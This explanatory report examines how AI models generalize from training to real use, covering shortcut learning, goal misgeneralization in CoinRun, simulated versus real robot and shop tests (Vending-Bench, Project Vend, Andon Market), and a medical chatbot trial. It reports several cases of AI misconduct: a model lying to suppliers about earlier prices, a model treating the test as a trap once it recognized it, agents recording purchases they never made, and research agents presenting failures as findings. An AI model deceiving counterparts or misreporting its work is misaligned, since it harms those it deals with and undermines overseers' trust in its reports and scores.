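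Next-word prediction can create shortcuts too. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a simple planning task that resembles reading a road map. Several roads lead out of a starting town, and each passes through a few more towns without branching. The model has to list the towns on the way to a given destination. In training, it sees the correct route so far whenever it predicts the next town, so from the second town on it can succeed just by following the road. Only the first choice requires working out which road leads to the destination, and the model doesn't learn to do this. In use, it has to choose the first town itself, so it picks a road at random and usually ends up in the wrong town.

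The tenant's problem is similar. A model trained on complete case files practises applying the law to facts that someone else has already found. It never practises the first step, deciding which facts to look for, because the files already contain the relevant ones.

### Underspecification

A model that recognizes cows by shape could also score 95% if it failed on blurred photographs, and the score would not distinguish it from the model that looks at grass. Researchers call this problem underspecification. Several models can fit the training data and the test but behave differently in use, so a good score doesn't show which one the developer has. The term comes from D'Amour and colleagues, whose *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022) found examples in image recognition, medicine and language. In one example, models that looked for diabetic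 eye disease in retinal photographs did about equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of a language model called BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same training data and differed only in random training details, such as the order of the examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object had swapped places. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that mostly checks for shared words will conclude that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

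A law firm could not choose between such copies by their test scores, and it would discover the difference only when a client's case depended on who owed money to whom. The firm would need questions on which the possible habits lead to different answers, so someone would have to guess those habits in advance. The inductive bias probe is an attempt to look for them more systematically.

### The CoinRun experiment and goal misgeneralization

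An agent can also learn to pursue something that only coincides with the intended goal during training. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past pits and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped the pits and avoided the monsters, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

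In the training levels, running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but its behaviour reliably leads to an outcome other than the intended one. The grass-based model becomes useless when the background changes, whereas the CoinRun agent remains competent at the wrong thing, which could do more damage in a system with real power to act. The reward was correct, so this failure differs from that of models that learn to exploit a faulty grader.

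The failure became less common when the researchers put the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels. A few counterexamples can therefore do much to reduce this kind of failure, provided that someone has noticed the coincidence.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) later extended the idea to language models in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. They gave DeepMind's model Gopher worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of the unknowns in a sum and then evaluates it. Every example had two unknowns. When they gave Gopher a sum with none, it still asked a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was.

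Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, reported a method that got an agent to collect the displaced coin without any new information about rewards in the changed levels. This is progress on CoinRun, but the game is an easy case because it has only two obvious candidates for the agent's goal. A model advising a tenant could pursue many goals, such as winning the case, ending the conversation quickly, or sounding confident.

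### Training on tasks with checkable answers

After next-word training, developers use reinforcement learning to train models further, much of it on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. In mathematics the program can check a final answer or a formal proof, and in programming it can run the code. As with robots trained in simulation, this gives the model far more practice than the real job could.

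Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both areas, where answers are easy to check automatically. Progress had not clearly sped up on another measure, WeirdML V2, which tested models without external tools, a setup that recent training had not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, so it could have missed a change.

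A program can verify some of a lawyer's work, such as a filing deadline or the interest owed on a tenant's deposit, but it can't verify whether the tenant should fight for the money. It is unclear how much a model learns about making such judgments by practising the tasks a program can check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* defines the true task as what the agent is meant to do, and a training proxy as "a related task that is easier to train for than the true task". In the paper's example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

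A model trained to predict other models' test results might also get better at designing experiments, because predicting well may require it to learn in detail what drives those models' behaviour. But it only learns how models behave in existing tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the model can become excellent at predicting their results without learning how to design a better test.

Human feedback can replace an answer key on tasks that people judge reliably. The paper focuses on tasks that people systematically misjudge. On these tasks, more human feedback teaches the model to make mistakes that people don't notice.

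*Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists three conditions for successful transfer: good performance on the training proxy must go together with good performance on the true task, this link must survive the move from training to real use, and the performance itself must survive that move too. The paper treats the move to real use as a smaller concern because developers can keep training a model on data from its actual work. The first condition is harder because nobody can confirm the link without a way to judge the true task. Developers would need either a theory of generalization good enough to predict transfer or better methods of judging work on difficult tasks, such as breaking a judgment into smaller ones that people can get right.

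Some people in the industry are more hopeful. According to the paper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in a 2026 interview that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will lead to general skill. The paper argues that the usual example of this, good writing, is better explained by direct training on human feedback.

### What the results of 2026 suggest about transfer

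The strongest evidence for the hopeful view comes from mathematics. Reinforcement learning has driven gains there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

A program that checks finished proofs can't identify which idea to try next. A model that finds new proofs must therefore have acquired something like mathematical judgment, even if only the end result could be checked during training. Such a model is strong evidence against the view that training on checkable tasks produces only routine skill.

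The same judgment may not appear where nobody can check the end result. Solving one in ten of the open problems it tried would be a remarkable result for a model in mathematics, where checking can separate the successes from the failures. But if one in ten of a legal adviser's suggestions were brilliant and no one could tell which, a tenant relying on them would be poorly served. A model given a ready-made problem also doesn't have to decide what is worth proving.

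*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organization METR, reports models' time horizons on mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America, time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. The researchers found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, as expected if some skill carries over from easier-to-score ones, though developers may also have trained models for such work directly.

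Models still performed poorly on some of those tasks. In one, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The most detailed evidence against easy transfer is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

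The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the graders. They didn't get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, although most of the twelve collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors.

The agents went wrong mostly in the decisions they made between those steps. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked, then presented the failures as findings. A copy of the model reviewed the papers over fifteen rounds and never accepted one. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach, and finished with more than half of their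 model budget unspent.

Those reviews made many of the same criticisms as the human experts, so developers might be able to use AI reviewers to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The experiment also covered only two papers, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so a quirk of one model or its software is a less likely explanation. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.6 Sol and the original model.

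Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite this experiment in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* after writing that there is "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The experiment is good evidence of a gap. The same agents did well at the checkable parts of a project and badly at the rest, which a general lack of ability can't explain. Training on checkable tasks is a plausible cause, but the experiment can't establish this because it didn't vary the training.

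Data from inside AI companies also point to a gap. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolation error may explain some of this difference, and real work can also be harder because the model lacks background that employees have, so the ratios don't measure failed transfer alone.

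There is less evidence that the gap is growing. The research experiment tested models from a single period, so it can't show a trend, and METR found improvement on both kinds of task. The gap could be widening if checkable skills are improving faster, which Epoch AI's results give some reason to suspect. To find out, researchers would have to give the same kind of open-ended project to successive generations of models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

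## Simulated environments compared with real ones: robots and a shop

A simulator is a program that stands in for the place where a model will work. It tracks the situation, takes in the model's actions and calculates what happens next. Developers use simulators for jobs that a model can't learn by answering questions, such as moving objects with a robot arm or running a shop. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) points out that time, cost, risk and the number of robots a laboratory has all limit practice in the real world. In a simulator, thousands of copies of a model can practise at once, and the program can undo damage such as a broken cup.

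### What a simulator leaves out

A typical robot simulator treats objects as rigid shapes, each with a mass and a coefficient of friction (a number for how well its surface grips). It calculates the forces between the objects and draws what the robot's camera would see, many times a second. In the real world, objects bend, cables tug at the arm, motors respond a little late and gripper pads wear smooth. Simulators leave out much of this, either because nobody has measured it or because calculating it would take too long.

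A model can come to depend on these simplifications without anyone noticing. Suppose every simulated mug has the same friction. Training strengthens any grip that holds the mug, and a light grip does that as well as a firm one. Nothing in training teaches the model to check for slipping, because a grip that worked once always works again. The model may then drop a wet mug in a real kitchen. Constant friction is a shortcut here, like the grass in the cow photographs.

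Errors in a simulator can do more harm than omissions. If the simulator lets solid objects overlap slightly, a model may learn to hold a mug by sinking the robot's gripper into it, and more practice will strengthen the habit. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that stand-ins for the real world that are "confidently wrong" can be worse than none.

### Domain randomization

Robotics researchers often deal with this through domain randomization, which means varying the simulator at random instead of trying to match reality exactly. They change the friction, weights, lighting, camera angle and motor delay between practice runs. They hope that a model trained on enough variations will work in the real world as if it were another variation.

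Let ξ stand for all the simulator's settings. Ordinary training looks for the model that succeeds most often under one best guess at the real settings. Domain randomization looks for the model with the highest

average of success(model, ξ), over settings ξ drawn at random from a chosen range

If the mug's friction varies between 0.2 and 1.0, a light grip fails in many of the runs, so training favours a firm grip or one that tightens when the mug slips. The developer doesn't need to know that a particular wet mug has a friction of 0.35, as long as the range includes it. Randomization adds messy cases to the training mix P from the earlier example, so that P contains the cases in Q, even if the proportions are wrong.

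Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. On real photographs, it was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres, which was good enough for a robot to pick the objects up. In OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a robot hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another until it dropped the block or ran out of time. On the real hand, the model trained with randomization completed a median of 13 turns, while the one trained without it completed a median of zero. But learning the task took about 100 years of simulated practice with randomization, compared with about three without it.

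Randomization only varies what the simulator represents. If all the simulated objects are rigid, varying their friction won't teach a model to lift a plastic bag. Someone also has to choose how widely to vary each property. A narrow range may miss the real value, and a very wide one may favour a grip so firm that it crushes paper cups.

### Robot models that memorized the LIBERO test

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which are foundation models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. By 2025, several had scored above 90%. But the standard test uses the same tasks as the demonstrations the models train on, with nearly the same layouts.

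*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% fell to as low as 0%. They still made the usual grasping movement when an unrelated object replaced the target, and their movements stayed the same when the instruction was gibberish.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven features one at a time, including the lighting and the camera angle. Modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. If each layout in the training data mostly comes with one task, a model can infer the task from the image alone.

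Both studies compared one simulation with another, so differences between simulated and real physics can't explain the drops. Models that scored 0% might still be able to learn the tasks with more varied training, which helped the CoinRun agent.

Some newer systems aren't trained specifically on demonstrations of this kind. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra began to control robots directly in 2026, issuing low-level commands without further training. Memorized layouts still can't be ruled out because, according to the survey, nobody outside the companies knows whether the models' general training included robot data. The survey also reports that frontier models are still worse at handling objects than at other tasks.

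### Measuring how well a simulator predicts real trials

Researchers can check a simulator by running the same models in it and on a real robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, using two measures. Let Sᵢ be model i's success rate in the simulator and Rᵢ its success rate on the real robot, with S̄ and R̄ as the averages over all models. The Pearson correlation is

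r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and near 0 when they have no linear relationship.

The second measure, mean maximum rank violation, compares the simulator's ranking of the models with their real ranking. If the simulator puts two models in the wrong order, the violation is the gap between their real success rates, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|; otherwise it is zero. The researchers take the largest violation involving each model and average these, so lower is better. The violation is much larger when the simulator ranks a bad model above a good one than when it swaps two models that are almost equally good.

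Here is a hypothetical example with four models and two simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Model C | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Model D | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.95 | −0.49 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 2.5 points | 48.75 points |

Simulator 1 misorders only B and C, whose real success rates differ by 5 points. Each has a largest violation of 5 and the other two models have none, so the average is 2.5. In Simulator 2, model D succeeds through a trick that works only in the simulator, perhaps sinking its gripper into the mug, and one such model is enough to make both measures poor.

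Simulator 1 does well on both measures even though all its scores are 10 to 30 points too low, so it is better for ranking models than for estimating how well each one performs. With only four models, a few lucky trials could change either figure considerably.

Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real results without replicating the real rooms exactly. They concentrated on matching the camera images and the arm's response to commands. So a simulator can be useful if it accurately reproduces the things that the models' success depends on. For a shop, these include what people want, what they will pay and what they say.

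### Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI agents by having them run businesses. Their *Vending-Bench* (2025) simulates a vending-machine business to measure whether a model can stay on course through a long series of easy steps. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders stock by email, sets prices, and sends a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash.

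No customer appears in the simulation. For each product, the language model GPT-4o makes up a reference price, a number of base sales, and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales fall as the price rises. A formula then works out each day's sales:

sales = base sales × price factor × weekday, month and weather factors × variety factor

Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5, so each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%. If the agent charges $2.20, which is 10% above the reference price, sales fall by 15% to 8.5 cans. On a rainy Monday in February, the weather and calendar might cut this by another 40%, to about 5. The variety factor rewards a good range of products and can halve sales if there are too many. The program then adds random noise and caps sales at the machine's stock.

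GPT-4o also writes the suppliers' emails. If the agent emails a real wholesaler, the program looks up information about the company online, and GPT-4o uses it to write a reply overnight. The goods arrive a few days after the agent places an order.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages a run. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task ran the same business for five hours through a chat window. The score was net worth (cash plus unsold stock at wholesale price).

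| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Approximate length of run | Profit per simulated day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 124 days | $14 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 107 days | $4 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 67 days | $5 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the paper's averages. They matter because the models had more days to make money than the person did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned nearly three times as much per day as the person, compared with five times as much in total, and o3-mini earned less per day than the person.

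Claude was also less reliable than the average suggests. It sold nothing in its worst run and increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, so the person did better than at least two of them. In one run, Claude tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived, wrongly concluded that the business had failed, and announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee continued to be charged, it tried to report this to the FBI.

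Net worth was a questionable measure of success as well. Of the ten runs by the two leading models, only one ended with more cash than the initial $500. In its highest-scoring run, Claude kept ordering new products instead of using those already in storage, which would have left a real owner with a storeroom full of unsold snacks.

### Project Vend

In early 2025, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius and lost money. Staff could message it on Slack, a workplace chat service, to ask for products or complain.

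Most of the failures Anthropic describes involve something that the simulation didn't contain.

| What happened in the shop | What the simulation lacked |
|---|---|
| Staff talked Claudius into discount codes, reductions on earlier quotes and free goods, including a tungsten cube | Customers who bargain |
| It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss | Sudden requests for unfamiliar goods |
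| It passed up $100 for a six-pack of Scottish soft drinks available online for $15 | Customers who make offers |
| It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Payments that the agent has to arrange |
| It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free | Competitors |

In the simulation, a price affected the day's sales only through the formula, so no one could persuade the agent to lower it. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson says performance differed mainly because real customers could interact with the agent. The article also reports that AI bots played the customers in the simulation, but the Vending-Bench paper describes only the formula.

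Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because of its training as a helpful assistant. If so, training encouraged the model to agree to what people asked, and the simulation didn't expose the problem because no customer in it ever asked for anything. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

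Vending-Bench was meant to expose breakdowns over long periods, and it does seem to have exposed one kind that later occurred in the real shop. At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer, and sent many emails to Anthropic's security staff. This resembles the simulated run that ended with an appeal to the FBI.

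The two tests differed in model, tools and length, so they don't give a fair comparison of the simulated shop with the real one. The simulated results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the real ones from its successor, Sonnet 3.7, so the real shop's loss doesn't measure how far any one model's performance fell. The human score in the simulation came from one person, and nobody ran the office shop for comparison. A human shopkeeper might also have struggled to sell cola there, because the fridge next to the shop was full of free drinks.

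The office shop's customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's staff began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. People can't negotiate with an ordinary vending machine, so Vending-Bench's silent customers may be more accurate for that business. The office shop was a better proxy for jobs in which an agent deals with people who want something from it. But the shop was still partly simulated, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler and Claudius's emails never left the experiment.

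Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) shows that the losses extended beyond one shop and one model. By then the company had seven machines in the offices of several firms and had used six language models to run them. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. One agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. But the machines were all at AI companies or firms close to the industry, where people tried to trick the agents several times on most days. Andon Labs acknowledges that this makes the tests less realistic, but prefers it because the attacks reveal weaknesses.

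### The second phase

In a follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), newer models ran the business, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic gave the agent customer-tracking software, a web browser and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It also told the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the changes that helped most.

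A second agent acting as chief executive was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which gave up the full price of a sale, not just part of it as a discount does. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

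Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Anthropic also writes that its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement came from an easier test.

Few designers would think to put the remaining failures in a simulator. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Domain randomization would not have helped, because it only varies what a simulator already contains.

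### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs then revised the simulation using what it had learned from the real machines. In *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may quote outrageous prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, trusted wholesalers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Each run lasts a year unless the business goes bankrupt. The score is the bank balance at the end, so stockpiling no longer helps.

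Most of the new difficulties come from suppliers, whereas most of Claudius's losses came from customers. Customers who want refunds make the simulation more like the real shop, but the published description doesn't mention any who haggle over prices. The simulated machine stands on a San Francisco street, where haggling would be unusual.

Scores on Vending-Bench have risen quickly. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, from the usual starting balance of $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models that month. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, which made $11,182.

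Some models earned part of this money by lying. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, a supplier matched an invented quote. A real wholesaler might ask for an invoice or refuse to deal with the company again, and a real company could face legal trouble. The final balance includes the money gained by lying but omits most of these possible consequences. GPT-6 Astra came first without lying, according to Andon Labs, so a high score doesn't require it.

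Models can also recognize that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including its elasticities, reference prices and base sales. The model interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and finished twelfth. Suspicion may have caused the poor trading, though the report doesn't establish this. Either way, if a model thinks its suppliers are fake, its score doesn't reliably show how it would treat real ones.

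Evidence conflicts on how close the leading models are to people at running a shop. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. Yet *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Petersson as saying of the real machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". In this case the simulation makes models look worse, relative to people, than the real shop does. But the $63,000 is an estimate, and Petersson's comment is an opinion, so neither is a measurement of human performance.

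Lichtenberg also describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Under the load, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. In the original Vending-Bench, the clock moves forward only when the agent acts or chooses to wait, so requests can't pile up while it is busy.

### A simulator checked against real sales

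*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a vending simulator that bases demand on sales records instead of having a language model generate it. The records cover 220,128 items sold by 99 machines in China over six months. An agent manages 20 simulated machines in places such as factories and campuses for 180 days, and pays for each restocking visit.

To check the simulator, the researchers estimated its demand from the earlier records and compared its predictions with the next eight weeks of sales at 67 machines. Predicted total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure. Predictions for single machines were much less accurate, with weekly errors adding up to 47% of sales. Assuming that each machine would keep selling at its average for the previous four weeks gave errors of 56%, so the simulator was only somewhat better than this obvious alternative.

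The researchers chose the price elasticities themselves, from 2.4 to 3.5 depending on the site, without checking how real customers respond to prices. GPT-6.1 Sol made by far the most money of the five models tested, although its prices were the furthest from what the simulator treats as ideal. Whether those prices would be mistakes in a real machine depends on how its customers respond to them.

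Shi and colleagues also ran a conventional stock-control program with fixed rules, which turned 40,000 yuan into about 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000, but the other four models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000. All five models made a profit, which might have looked impressive without the program's result for comparison.

A simulator that matches past sales may not predict which agent would do best with real machines. To test this, researchers would need to have several of the models run real machines too, then calculate a correlation and a rank violation as they do for robots. No such study has been done for Vending-Bench or AutoVend.

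### The San Francisco store and the Stockholm café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna recruited the staff. It predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought that was unlikely.

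By September, the balance had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter visited on a sunny afternoon and found no other customers and an odd mixture of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. In Vending-Bench, each product has a base level of sales, so there is some demand for almost anything the agent stocks. In the real shop, Luna had to find out what people in the neighbourhood wanted, and it apparently did not do so.

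Luna also dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. Vending-Bench was designed to test for this kind of forgetting, so the simulation covers this failure.

At about the same time, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing an Associated Press story, reports that in its first weeks Mona took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. Mona obtained permits and opened accounts with wholesalers, but ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026). When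 the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. The simulated business is a vending machine, which sells goods as they arrive, so an agent can do well in the simulation without checking whether staff have the equipment to prepare what it orders.

The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. Vending-Bench 2 doesn't subtract model fees from its scores. A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810, which is small compared with the earnings of an agent that makes $15,000 but could wipe out the profit of a quiet café.

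These businesses are weak evidence of how well the models manage, because many new shops and cafés lose money under human owners too, and Andon Labs didn't open a similar shop nearby with a human manager for comparison. The staff also make it hard to tell how much the models contributed to the results. One clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks that Slashdot reprinted, that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist.

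### A test with real money

In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 online businesses that models had invented and run with real money. All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made 12 sales. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help.

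| | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and won because it spent the least. A model that did nothing would have beaten all three. New businesses normally spend money for months before they earn it back, and 77 hours is too short to tell a sensible investment from a wasteful one. The test was therefore a poor proxy for running a business, even though the customers and the money were real.

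## Tests that leave out or simulate the user

The office shop lost money largely because its customers bargained, which nobody in the simulation could do. Many tests of language models leave out the user, as the exam question about the tenant's deposit did. Others have a second language model play the user.

Doctors begin by interviewing the patient, which they call taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient says and the tidy written case that most medical benchmarks start from. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark that supplies the history therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis.

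### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial to measure how reliable LLMs are as medical assistants when ordinary people ask the questions. They published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone read one or two scenarios,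 chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in a little under half of cases, with odds 1.76 times as high. The chatbots made no significant difference to the course of action people chose. About 43% of those choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

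### Where the information got lost

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when it had the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's messages to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 points from the first row to the second and by at least 34 points from the second to the third, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had already mentioned a right answer.

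To find out why the chatbots did worse in conversation, the researchers read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the user's first message left out needed information, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two people described the student's headache in very similar messages, and GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to an emergency department.

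The later loss happened when people chose among the suggestions. The chatbots named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, barely better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions. The 94.9% also looks generous, because a model's answer counted as a success if it included one relevant condition, while a patient has to decide which condition on the list to act on.

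### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

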